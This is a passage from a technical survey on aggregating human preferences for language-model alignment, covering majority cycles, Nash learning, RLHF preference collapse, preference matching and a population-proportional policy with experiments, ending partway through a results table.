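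Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labellers typically rank only a few responses, and they leave open what happens when both m and n grow. Their fixed-panel results are most relevant when the whole population is a few specific people, such as a household that shares an assistant. When labellers are sampled from a wider public, a mixed policy may reflect only which people the developer happened to recruit.

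Even when there really is no winner, Nash learning may preserve little diversity of opinion, because many responses are rewordings of the same answer. Suppose 70% of people prefer every wording of y1 to every wording of y2, and majority preferences among the wordings of y1 form a cycle that includes all of them. Nash learning then gives a mixed policy, but one that only varies the wording of y1 and never gives y2, the minority's answer.

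### Cycles among real people

Evidence from panels shows that majority cycles are fairly common but less frequent than random rankings would produce. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two panels of five professional designers compared images from four AI models on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. Majority preferences contained a cycle for 84 of the 720 prompts (12%), and the rate ranged from 6% to 15% across criteria. If designers ranked the images at random, the rate would be 21%. The released data contained no cycles within any one designer's choices, so the majority cycles came from differences between designers.

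Zhu and colleagues applied the same measure to older datasets by repeatedly drawing five people and four items. The rate was 11% for types of sushi, 15% for films and 6% for AI-generated images in the HPSv2 dataset. These rates are for panels of five and could rise or fall in larger panels, as the table above shows.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that their low cycle rates rule out factions with different tastes, but low rates are compatible with a sharp division into two factions. If a panel of five splits in two and everyone in a faction has the same ranking, the larger faction has at least three members, so its ranking wins every majority vote and no cycle can occur.

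Elections with large electorates nearly always have a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, and *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports one in all but 13 of 1,171 elections. But only 74% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service had a Condorcet winner. The polls that had one averaged nine options and 33 ballots, which is closer than the large elections to the small panels in the theorems.

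Some elections have no option that beats every other because of ties. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of elections had an option that beat every other, and another 8% had one that never lost but tied at least once. The collection also includes sports results, such as those of the Tour de France, as elections, so its rates do not describe human opinion alone. Large electorates can have real cycles too, and Liu and colleagues cite an example that Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard published in 2001.

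None of these datasets combines a large population with hundreds of responses to the same prompt, so they do not show how often a language model's responses lack a winner. The elections have many voters but far fewer options than a language model has responses, and the designers compared only four images.

Votes on the website Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) provide much larger samples, but they compare models across many prompts instead of responses to one prompt. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, used them to test the Bradley–Terry model, under which the log odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models and found that 4.2% of the variation in log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

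The log odds can have a cyclic component even when there is no majority cycle. If 70% prefer y1 to y2, 70% prefer y2 to y3 and 60% prefer y1 to y3, the log odds around the loop add up to about 1.3, whereas Bradley–Terry requires them to add up to zero. But the majority preferences still follow the order y1, y2, y3, which a reward can capture. Xing also notes that pooling votes from different prompts and people can create a cyclic component.

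*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis of 1.8 million Arena votes, found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts, apparently because people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this and for ties barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so Bradley–Terry can be wrong about the size of majorities and still rank nearly all the models correctly.

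Small samples can also create cycles that disappear as data accumulates. *Game Arena* (2026) ranks language models by their results in strategic games, which involve the same statistical problem even though they don't measure human preferences. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average. Samples as large as the complete dataset averaged 0.05 cycles, and the dataset itself had none.

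### Inconsistency within one judge

Many developers replace human labellers with a language model that judges pairs of responses. A single judge can also produce cycles, but these come from its own inconsistency rather than from disagreement between people. They violate Liu and colleagues' assumption that every labeller has a consistent ranking.

*Voting with the Graph* (2025) found cycles in up to 6.7% of samples from leading AI judges and attributed them mainly to random error. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found cycles in 2% of triples in one set of labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found GPT-4o less inconsistent than the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages are not directly comparable, because a sample with several responses contains several triples, which gives it more chances to include a cycle.

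The inconsistency also depends on how similar the responses are. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo was generally less consistent when the models it compared were closer in performance. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was more inconsistent throughout, which the study attributes to biases that affect a judge's choice more when it cannot tell which response is better. All of these judges are old, so the rates may not apply to current models.

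The source of a cycle matters for Nash learning because the algorithm treats all cycles alike. If one judge's errors form a cycle and no response beats all the others, the trained policy will be mixed even if every user agrees on the best response. Asking the judge about each pair several times and averaging the verdicts can remove cycles caused by random error, but not cycles caused by a consistent bias. Averaging each person's repeated answers would not remove the cycle in the 40/30/30 population either.

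## Can output probabilities match the population's preference shares?

A mixed policy can still give a large minority's preferred answer almost no probability, as in the example of the population split 49/49/2. Preference matching is a stricter standard that requires the probability of each response to equal a target share derived from people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer y1 to y2, the model should give y1 60% of the time and y2 40%. A change to RLHF achieves this in theory when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but Nash learning cannot achieve it just by changing its payoff.

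### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

Suppose the reward model represents the 60/40 split exactly, so that exp(r(y1) − r(y2)) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The solution to the RLHF problem then gives

π(y1)/π(y2) = (π_ref(y1)/π_ref(y2)) · 1.5^(1/τ).

If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and τ is 0.1, the odds in favor of y1 are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model produces y1 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that RLHF vastly overrepresents the majority. More data would not prevent this effect, known as preference collapse, because the reward model here is already correct.

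At τ = 1, the odds are 1.5 and the model outputs y1 exactly 60% of the time, but only because the reference policy assigns both responses equal probability. The table shows y1's probability under other reference policies.

| Reference probability of y1 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

Adjusting τ does not always correct this. A τ of about 0.16 would produce 60% in the first row, but no τ would do so in the last row, because the reference policy already gives y1 odds of 9 to 1 and the reward can only raise them.

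Real reference policies are often far more lopsided. Xiao, Li and colleagues (*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, 2024) generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities. The reference policy usually put nearly all of the pair's probability on one response, while the reward model's shares were much more even. They suspect that length partly explains this. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so ten extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make a response about 1,000 times less likely.

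They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the bias, because the reference policy remains a factor in the solution.

### Replacing the reference penalty with entropy

Xiao and colleagues instead reward the policy for its entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y). Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same response and highest when all responses are equally likely. Training now maximises

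Σ π(y) r(y) + H(π).

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help. Raising π(y) changes the objective at a rate of r(y) − log π(y) − 1, so this rate must be the same for every response. Therefore log π(y) equals r(y) plus a constant, and

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)).

In the 60/40 case, the objective is 0.92 at the matching policy, 0.90 for an even split and 0.41 for always giving y1.

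If the Bradley–Terry model is true, this policy matches the population's preference shares for every pair at once. Suppose three responses, y1, y2 and y3, have exp(r) equal to 3, 2 and 1. The policy gives them with probabilities 50%, 33% and 17%. When it gives either y1 or y2, it gives y1 60% of the time, which is also the share of people who prefer y1 to y2.

Entropy is essentially the only bonus that works. Let R(π(y)) be any smooth bonus that depends on a response's own probability. At the optimum, r(y) + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for all responses. The matching policy has r(y) = log π(y) plus a constant, so the derivative of πR(π) must equal −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives

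R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The last two terms add up to a constant when averaged over the policy, so they don't affect training and only the entropy term remains.

The weight on entropy must be exactly 1. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an older family of methods, also rewards entropy but with an adjustable weight, and a weight of 0.1 would bring back the 98/2 split. The result also depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward model doubles every difference in score, the odds become 1.5² and y1's probability rises to 69%.

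Xiao and colleagues require output probabilities to match preference shares only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. If 40% of people prefer a false answer to a factual question, that does not justify a model giving that answer 40% of the time.

### From a few responses to text

Plain entropy regularisation failed when Xiao and colleagues applied it to text. They measured perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability a model gives each token, so lower values usually indicate more natural text. Meta's small language model OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344 with the entropy bonus, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. The increase was smaller for Meta's larger Llama-2-7B, which reached 7.15 with the bonus and 5.48 under standard RLHF.

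They suspect that the number of possible responses is the cause, and a rough calculation supports this. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. Even if each meaningless string scores 20 points below a good answer, their combined weight is about 10³⁸ times that of the good answer. Standard RLHF avoids this problem because the reference policy gives meaningless strings almost no probability.

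Counting strings also distorts the balance between sensible answers. Suppose y1 has one wording, y2 has three equally good ones, and 60% of people prefer y1 to any wording of y2. Then y1 has weight 1.5 and each wording of y2 has weight 1, so the matching policy gives y1 only a third of the time. The policy matches the preference shares for each pair of strings but not the share of people who favour each view, and it fails cloning-consistency.

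The conditional version of the method deals with nonsense but not with duplicates. It sets a threshold, α, and trains the policy to maximise the average of

- r(y) − log π(y), if π_ref(y) ≥ α;
- r(y) − log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), if π_ref(y) < α.

The solution is proportional to exp(r(y)) for responses above the threshold and to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)) for those below it. The relative probabilities of responses above the threshold therefore match the reward model for any α, while the reference policy still suppresses unlikely text.

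The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At most three complete responses can each have a probability of 0.3 or more, so these thresholds make sense only if the training code applies them to individual tokens. Each token below the threshold then multiplies the response's weight by that token's reference probability. Exact matching is guaranteed only among responses in which every token meets the threshold, and most long answers must contain at least one token that doesn't.

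### What the experiments found

Xiao and colleagues trained both models on a public dataset of 112,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each of 12,500 test prompts, they generated two responses and compared the policy's split between them with the reward model's. Their metric, preference matching divergence, is the average KL divergence between these two splits, and zero means a perfect match. The table shows the threshold with the lowest divergence in each setting.

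| Model and method | Divergence | Perplexity | Average length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, τ = 1, standard | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, τ = 1, conditional (α = 0.3) | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, τ = 1, standard | 1.17 | 6.64 | 89 | 1.84 |
| OPT-1.3B, τ = 1, conditional (α = 0.5) | 0.89 | 6.78 | 241 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B, τ = 0.1, standard | 1.16 | 6.81 | 110 | 1.85 |
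| OPT-1.3B, τ = 0.1, conditional (α = 0.5) | 0.68 | 7.08 | 229 | 1.71 |

The conditional method reduced divergence in every setting tested. The headline improvements are 29% for Llama-2-7B at τ = 1 and 41% for OPT-1.3B at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1, the improvement for OPT-1.3B is 24%. However, the experiments compute the target after dividing the learned reward by τ, so at τ = 0.1 a learned split of 60/40 becomes 98/2. Unless the learned rewards were ten times too small, this is the collapse the method is meant to prevent.

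The trained policies are closer to the target than standard RLHF but still far from matching it. A model that always gives one response when the reward model is evenly split between two responses has a divergence of only 0.69. Llama-2-7B's divergence is 1.57, which is what a model would have if it always gave a response to which the reward model assigns a 21% share.

The conditional method also more than doubled the length of the answers in the settings above, and it lowered entropy in every setting even though it rewards entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on likely responses. They did not compare the policies with people's preferences, so the results show only how well the policies follow the reward model.

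Dropping the KL penalty also removes its protection against mistakes in the reward model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) found that training with an entropy bonus often over-optimised the reward, while methods with a KL constraint remained stable. The conditional version keeps some of this protection because it still penalises departures from the reference policy on unlikely text.

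### Which payoffs keep the guarantees of Nash learning?

Nash learning might match the population's preference shares if the payoff were Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) instead of P(y ≻ y′), for some function Ψ. Shi and colleagues proved guarantees for such payoffs, assuming that no two responses tie. The table gives the exact conditions on Ψ under which these guarantees hold.

| Guarantee | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
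| The model always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |
| It also mixes whenever there is no winner | The condition above, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) |
| It gives only responses from the Smith set | The first condition, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) |

The last two rows also assume that Ψ has no jump at 1/2.

Under the first condition, a model that always outputs the Condorcet winner receives at least the payoff for a tie, Ψ(1/2), against any rival policy. Any other policy receives less than Ψ(1/2) against a rival that always outputs the Condorcet winner.

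The second condition requires that a win and the corresponding loss together be worth at least as much as two ties. The model can then average at least Ψ(1/2) against any rival policy by using the same policy. Without a Condorcet winner, every response loses to some other response, so the model cannot guarantee that average with a single response and must randomize among several.

A payoff that weights losses more heavily than wins breaks this condition. Suppose a tie is worth 0, a win with preference share t is worth t − 1/2, and a loss subtracts three times what a win by the same margin would add. Three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by 70% to 30%, and all three beat a fourth response, y4, by 51% to 49%. An equal mixture of the three averages −0.13 against itself, while y4 never does worse than −0.03. The model therefore always outputs y4, even though it loses to every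 other response.

Rewarding wins more than losses satisfies the second condition but not the third. Suppose there are two such 70/30 cycles, and every response in the upper cycle beats every response in the lower one by 51% to 49%. If wins count three times as much as losses, an equilibrium policy gives the lower cycle a probability of about 42%, even though the Smith set contains only the upper cycle.

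The game is symmetric when the third condition holds with equality. The usual payoff, Ψ(t) = t, satisfies this equality, and so does the log odds, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)). Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds are r(y) − r(y′), so this payoff generalises the RLHF objective to populations whose preferences no reward function can represent.

Shi and colleagues use this condition to warn about trained preference models. Several models in use do not force the predictions for y1 over y2 and y2 over y1 to add up to 1, so a model may predict 70% for the first and 35% for the second. This can make the game asymmetric, and the trained policy may then produce responses outside the Smith set.

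### Why no payoff can match every target

Matching conflicts with Condorcet consistency even when there are only two responses. If 60% of people prefer y1 to y2, a Condorcet-consistent method must always give y1, while a matching policy gives it 60% of the time. A policy that always gives y1 beats the matching policy by 54% to 46%. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) defines an aligned policy as one that no rival beats, so the matching policy is not aligned by that definition.

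A payoff that achieves matching must therefore violate the first condition in the table. Such payoffs exist when there are two responses. The following game is based on one by Shi and colleagues.

| | Rival gives y1 | Rival gives y2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives y1 | 1 | −2/3 |
| Model gives y2 | −3/2 | 1 |

The model gains when it gives the same response as its rival, and the rival gains when the responses differ. If the model gives y1 with probability 0.6, its average payoff is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3/2 = 0 against y1 and −0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0 against y2. Any other policy has a negative average payoff against one of the two responses, so 60/40 is the only equilibrium policy.

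With n responses, the payoff for coinciding must be n − 1. A language model has an enormous and usually unknown number of possible responses, so developers cannot set this payoff in practice.

Shi and colleagues therefore restrict the payoff to what can be learned from comparisons. The payoff must be a constant, C, when a player gives the same response as the rival, and f(πᵢ/πⱼ) when the player gives response i against a different response j, where π is the target policy and f is a smooth function. Neither C nor f may depend on the target or on n. Under Bradley–Terry, the share of people who prefer i to j depends only on the ratio πᵢ/πⱼ, so every smooth Ψ gives a payoff of this form. They prove that no payoff of this form makes the target the unique equilibrium policy for every target whose probabilities are all positive.

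The argument has four steps.

1. If the target is the only equilibrium policy, it must earn the same payoff against every response j. Otherwise the model could change its probabilities slightly and remain in equilibrium. So C·πⱼ + Σ πᵢ f(πᵢ/πⱼ), summed over all i other than j, is the same for every j.
2. Now change the target by moving a little probability from one response to another, and compare the effect on this sum for two other responses, j and l. The sums must stay equal. Writing g(x) = f(x) + x f′(x), this requires g(x/πⱼ) − g(x/πₗ) to be the same for every x.
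3. Only functions of the form g(x) = a log x + b have this property, so f(x) is a combination of log x, a constant and 1/x. Substituting f into the first step rules out the logarithm and leaves f(x) = C + c(1/x + n − 1).
4. If c is not zero, f depends on n, which the assumptions forbid. If c is zero, every payoff equals C, so every policy is an equilibrium policy and the target is not unique.

In the third step, Shi and colleagues remove the logarithm by taking a limit as x approaches zero, which assumes that g behaves well there. Direct substitution gives the same result without that assumption. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a continuous but non-smooth function could achieve matching.

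### How a regulariser escapes the theorem

The theorem covers games in which the payoff is the players' only incentive. Shi and colleagues suggest that adding a regulariser, such as a KL penalty, may change the result, since Xiao and colleagues achieved matching in RLHF by changing the regulariser.

Adding a KL penalty to the ordinary payoff is not enough to make output probabilities match preference shares. If a share s of people prefer y1 to y2 and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the equilibrium log odds of y1 over y2 are (s − 1/2)/τ, where τ is the weight of the penalty. Matching a 60/40 split requires a τ of about 0.25, but matching a 90/10 split requires about 0.18, so no single τ works for all prompts.

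The log-odds payoff can make output probabilities match the preference shares. Under Bradley–Terry, the payoff is r(y) − r(y′), so the rival's choice shifts all of the model's payoffs equally and does not affect which policy is best. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* shows that, with a KL penalty of weight 1, the equilibrium is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)). With a uniform reference policy, or an entropy bonus in place of the penalty, this becomes the matching policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the equilibrium is unique because the penalty gives each player a single best reply.

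The paper does not present this as an answer to the impossibility theorem, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) still lists the theorem as a limit of game-theoretic alignment. This way around the theorem is also of limited use, because when Bradley–Terry is true, the game reduces to Xiao and colleagues' method and has the same problems with nonsense and duplicates. The game can add something to that method only when Bradley–Terry is false, and then it is unclear which distribution the game should match.

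### What to match when Bradley–Terry is false

Developers can always fit a reward r and make the model's output probabilities proportional to exp(r), but the resulting distribution may not resemble anyone's preferences. For the five labellers, a model matched to the fitted rewards outputs y1 51% of the time, y2 11% and y3 38%. Yet three of the five rank y3 first, and all five prefer y1 to y2.

A second candidate is the average of individuals' own choice probabilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a 2025 result that pooled RLHF differs from this average by an amount that depends on how widely preferences vary. Suppose half the people choose among three responses with weights of 9, 3 and 1, and the other half with weights of 1, 3 and 9. The average probabilities are about 38%, 23% and 38%. But when the two groups' comparisons are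 pooled, every pair of responses splits evenly, so a reward fitted to them gives each response a probability of one third.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* defines a target distribution that needs no reward. The procedure starts from any response x and draws a new response y with probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(U(x, y)), where U can be the log odds that people prefer y to x. It repeats this step from each new response. The share of time spent on each response converges to a unique distribution, even when majority preferences form a cycle. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reference policy is uniform, this distribution is the matching policy.

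The table compares several candidates for the 40/30/30 population, using a uniform reference policy wherever one is needed.

| Target | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of first choices | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| exp(r) from the best Bradley–Terry fit | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Markov chain with log odds | 38% | 32% | 31% |
| Game with log-odds payoff and a KL penalty of weight 1 | 39% | 31% | 30% |
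| Maximal lottery | 40% | 20% | 40% |

If everyone's ranking came from the same Luce model, the first four rows would be identical, and the maximal lottery would always select the response with the highest weight. Without that assumption, the rows summarise a divided population in different ways, and choosing between them is partly a question of fairness. Shi and colleagues leave how to define the target as an open problem. First-choice shares have the clearest meaning, because each is the percentage of people who rank a given response first, but pairwise comparisons do not generally determine them.

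## How much of the population's distribution can pairwise comparisons recover?

Pairwise comparisons rarely determine the share of people who rank each response first, which is the probability random dictatorship would give that response. They do set an upper limit on each share, and Kim and colleagues use these limits to build a policy that gives every response a probability of at least a known fraction of its share.

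### Populations that comparisons cannot tell apart

Two populations can split evenly on every pair of responses and still differ in their first choices. For example, suppose half of the first population ranks the responses y1 > y2 > y3 and the other half ranks them y3 > y2 > y1. In the second population, half ranks them y2 > y1 > y3 and the other half y3 > y1 > y2. Random dictatorship would choose y1 half the time in the first population and never in the second, but a method that uses only comparisons must give the same policy for both. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the exact pairwise shares are identical.

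The problem does not depend on ties. Kim and colleagues give an example with two populations. In the first, three equal groups rank the options y1 > y2 > y3, y2 > y1 > y3 and y3 > y1 > y2. In the second, two thirds of people rank them y1 > y2 > y3 and one third rank them y3 > y2 > y1. In both populations, two thirds prefer y1 to y2, y1 to y3, and y2 to y3. But first choices are split equally among the three options in the first population, while in the second, two thirds of people put y1 first, one third put y3 first and nobody puts y2 first.

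Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024) prove in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* that even a developer who knows exactly how people rank every set of M − 1 responses out of M cannot always tell which response has the most first places. In their construction, y1 and y2 are next to each other in every ranking, with a random set of the other responses above them. y1 comes before y2 if the number of responses above them is even, and after y2 if it is odd. Swapping y1 and y2 throughout gives a second population.

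Leaving out y1 or y2 hides which of the two ranks higher, and leaving out any other response hides whether an even number of responses rank above y1 and y2. Yet some people in the original population rank y1 first, while nobody in the swapped one does. For three responses, the construction gives the two evenly split populations above. For four, a quarter of the original population ranks y1 first. This share halves with each further response and is below 0.4% for ten, so the construction rules out exact recovery but not a good approximation.

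### A policy built from each response's worst result

Let w_i be the share of people who rank response y_i first. All of them prefer y_i to any rival y, so P(y_i ≻ y) is at least w_i. This holds for every rival, including the one against which y_i does worst. Therefore

w_i ≤ u_i, where u_i is the smallest value of P(y_i ≻ y) over all rivals y.

Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this limit:

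π(y_i) = u_i / (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_M).

In the 40/30/30 population, y1's lowest support is 40%, against y3. The lowest for y2 is 30%, against y1, and the lowest for y3 is 30%, against y2. These limits add up to 1, so the policy is exactly (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the true shares of first choices.

The table compares this policy with Nash learning without a KL penalty. The percentages refer to y1, y2 and y3.

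| Population | First choices | Limits u | Proportional policy | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40/30/30 | 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 40%, 30%, 30% | 40%, 20%, 40% |
| 49/49/2 cycle | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 49%, 49%, 2% | 96%, 2%, 2% |
| Five labellers | 40%, 0%, 60% | 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 40%, 0%, 60% | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| Evenly split, first version | 50%, 0%, 50% | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 33%, 33%, 33% | Any mixture |
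| Evenly split, second version | 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 33%, 33%, 33% | Any mixture |

The policy is exact in the first three rows because the limits add up to 1. The true shares also add up to 1 and none can exceed its limit, so each share must equal its limit. Developers can calculate the sum of the limits from the comparisons alone, and it is always 1 when there are only two responses.

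With three responses, any first-choice shares that respect the limits u_i and add up to 1 are consistent with the comparisons, since a person who ranks y1 first can put the other two in either order. With four or more responses, the requirement that each person have a consistent ranking, which the limits do not use, can exclude some of these shares.

### How proportional is the policy?

Since u_i is at least w_i, the policy satisfies

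π(y_i) ≥ w_i / (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_M).

Kim and colleagues call this kind of guarantee population-proportional alignment. In the evenly split populations, the limits add up to 1.5, so each response gets at least two thirds of its share. The guarantee is tight here because half the people in the first population rank y1 first and the model gives y1 a third of the time.

The guarantee weakens as the sum of the limits grows. For any two responses, the limits u_i and u_j add up to at most P(y_i ≻ y_j) + P(y_j ≻ y_i), which is 1. The limits therefore average at most 1/2 and their sum is at most M/2, so every response gets at least 2/M of its share.

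No method that uses only comparisons can guarantee a better fraction than 2/M for all populations. Suppose people split evenly on every pair of responses. Any policy must give at least one of the M responses a probability of at most 1/M. The data are consistent with a population in which half the people rank that response first, half rank it last, and the other responses are ranked in random order. That response's share is then 1/2, but the policy gives it at most 1/M, which is at most 2/M of its share.

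For a thousand responses, the worst-case guaranteed fraction of 2/M is only 0.2%, but it can be much higher when the population is less evenly balanced. Kim and colleagues simulated people whose scores combined a common quality for each response with an equal amount of individual variation. With 20 responses, the most popular one was the first choice of about 25% of people, and the guaranteed fraction averaged 34%, against a worst case of 10%.

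The guarantee sets only a minimum for each response, so a compromise response can get far more probability than its share of first choices. Suppose ten equal groups each have a different first choice, but all rank an eleventh response second. In a comparison with any of the other ten, 90% of people prefer the eleventh response, so its limit is 0.9 and the others' limits are 0.1. The policy gives the eleventh response 47% of the time, although nobody ranks it first. This may be a good outcome, but it isn't proportional to first choices.

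The policy can even reverse the order of two responses' popularity. In another example from Kim and colleagues, 30% of people rank y1 > y2 > y3, 10% rank y2 > y3 > y1, 30% rank y3 > y1 > y2, and 30% rank y3 > y2 > y1. The limits for y1, y2 and y3 are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, so the policy gives y1 23% of the time and y2 31%, even though three times as many people rank y1 first as rank y2 first, and 60% prefer y1 to y2.

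Unlike maximal lotteries, the policy is monotonic. Moving a response up someone's ranking can only raise its limit and lower the limits of other responses, so its probability never falls. The policy is also Pareto efficient, because a response that everyone ranks below another has a limit of zero.

### How much can a group gain by lying?

Suppose the people who rank y_k first coordinate their answers to raise its probability, while everyone else answers honestly. They cannot raise u_k, because they already prefer y_k in every comparison. They can lower the limits of other responses, but not below those responses' true shares, which add up to 1 − w_k. The probability of y_k is therefore at most

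u_k / (u_k + 1 − w_k) ≤ (1 + w_k)/2.

Kim and colleagues call this property population-bounded manipulability, and neither RLHF nor Nash learning has it. In one of their examples, 30% of people rank y1 > y2 > y3, 45% rank y2 > y1 > y3, and 25% rank y3 > y1 > y2. If everyone is honest, RLHF and Nash learning always output y1. If the 45% falsely rank y1 last, RLHF always outputs y2, and Nash learning outputs it 40% of the time. Under the proportional policy, the same lie raises y2's probability from 36% to 45%, which is its share of first choices.

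The bound is loose for a small group whose favourite response is also a popular compromise. When w_k is near 0 and u_k is near 1, the bound allows a probability of about one half, but honest answers would already give that response a high probability.

The bound also measures success only by the probability of the group's first choice. In the example, the lie lowers the probability of the group's second choice from 44% to 30% and raises that of its last choice from 20% to 25%. If members of the group value their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, the lie benefits them only if they value their second choice below about 0.64.

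### Moving towards the majority's choice

Like preference matching, proportionality conflicts with Condorcet consistency, because a Condorcet-consistent method never gives the minority's choice in a 60/40 split. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a compromise with a parameter β:

π(y_i) is proportional to u_i · exp(β·u_i).

At β = 0, this is the original policy. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest limit, the one whose worst result is best. A Condorcet winner has a limit above 1/2, and every other response has a limit below 1/2 because it loses to the winner. So if there is a Condorcet winner, the model always gives it when β is very large.

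| β | 60/40 | 51/49 | 40/30/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 40% | 51%, 49% | 40%, 30%, 30% |
| 10 | 92%, 8% | 56%, 44% | 64%, 18%, 18% |
| 100 | 100%, 0% | 88%, 12% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

The same β changes the policy less when opinion is closely divided, so large minorities keep more of their probability. But in the 40/30/30 population, a large β makes the model always give y1, although 60% prefer y3 to y1. Nash learning would still give all three responses there.

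### Paraphrases and mistakes

The guarantee applies to each response separately, which is a problem when many responses express the same view. Suppose 60% of people prefer y1 to y2, and y1 has ten wordings. If people split evenly between every pair of wordings, each wording has a limit of 0.5, while y2 has a limit of 0.4. The probability of y2 then falls from 40% to 7%, whereas random dictatorship would keep it at 40%.

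The limits also assume that people answer every comparison according to a fixed ranking. Suppose everyone ranks y1 first, but annotators pick the wrong response 10% of the time. Then y1 has a limit of 0.9, below its true share of 1, and every other response has a limit of 0.1. The policy gives y1 half the time with ten responses and 8% of the time with a hundred. Setting β to 10 would raise y1 above 99% with ten responses, but it would also lower the probability of responses that real minorities prefer.

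Asking the same annotators twice would distinguish these mistakes from a lasting minority of 10%, but guaranteeing a correct result takes a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues show that when the lasting disagreement on a question is 0.1 from the decision threshold, about 15,000 repeated pairs of answers and 61,000 single answers are enough to classify it correctly with 95% confidence. Their simulations used at most 64 repeated pairs and 512 single answers per question, but the cases to be distinguished were further apart.

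### Experiments with films and language models

Kim and colleagues first tested the policy on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons from these rankings. They measured how often people would prefer the policy's film to one drawn uniformly at random. They also divided the policy's probability of choosing each film by the share of people who ranked it first, and took the lowest ratio. A lowest ratio of 1 means the policy is perfectly proportional.

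| Method | Win rate | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional policy, β = 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
| Proportional policy, largest β tested | 78% | 0 |
| RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |

Every film therefore got at least 49% of its share at β = 0, well above the roughly 26% guaranteed by the average limit of 0.19. The win rate favours RLHF because RLHF maximises the Borda score, which is essentially a film's win rate against a random film. Manipulation by a single group raised the probability of its favourite film by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under the proportional policy with β = 1.

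A language model has too many possible responses for developers to compare every pair. Kim and colleagues therefore train a selector that takes a response and picks the alternative most likely to beat it. The training penalises the selector for picking alternatives that lost to the response. The selector's picks give an estimate of u, and a second phase trains the policy towards the corresponding probabilities. Any pair without a recorded comparison counts as an even split, which makes the estimates rough when data are sparse.

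They tested this method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. In the first task, the model answered ten versions of a question about its favourite colour, with ten possible answers. The training data were 10,000 comparisons from 1,000 simulated people. The other two tasks used 52,000 prompts from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, with one comparison per prompt. One contrasted answers for schoolchildren with answers for PhD students, and the other friendly with unfriendly answers. In both, 80% of the simulated population preferred one kind of answer and 20% preferred the other. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified the model's answers. Win rates are measured against the original model.

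| Task | Measure | β = 0 | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.01 | β = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Win rate | 62% | 69% | 70% | 84% | 86% |
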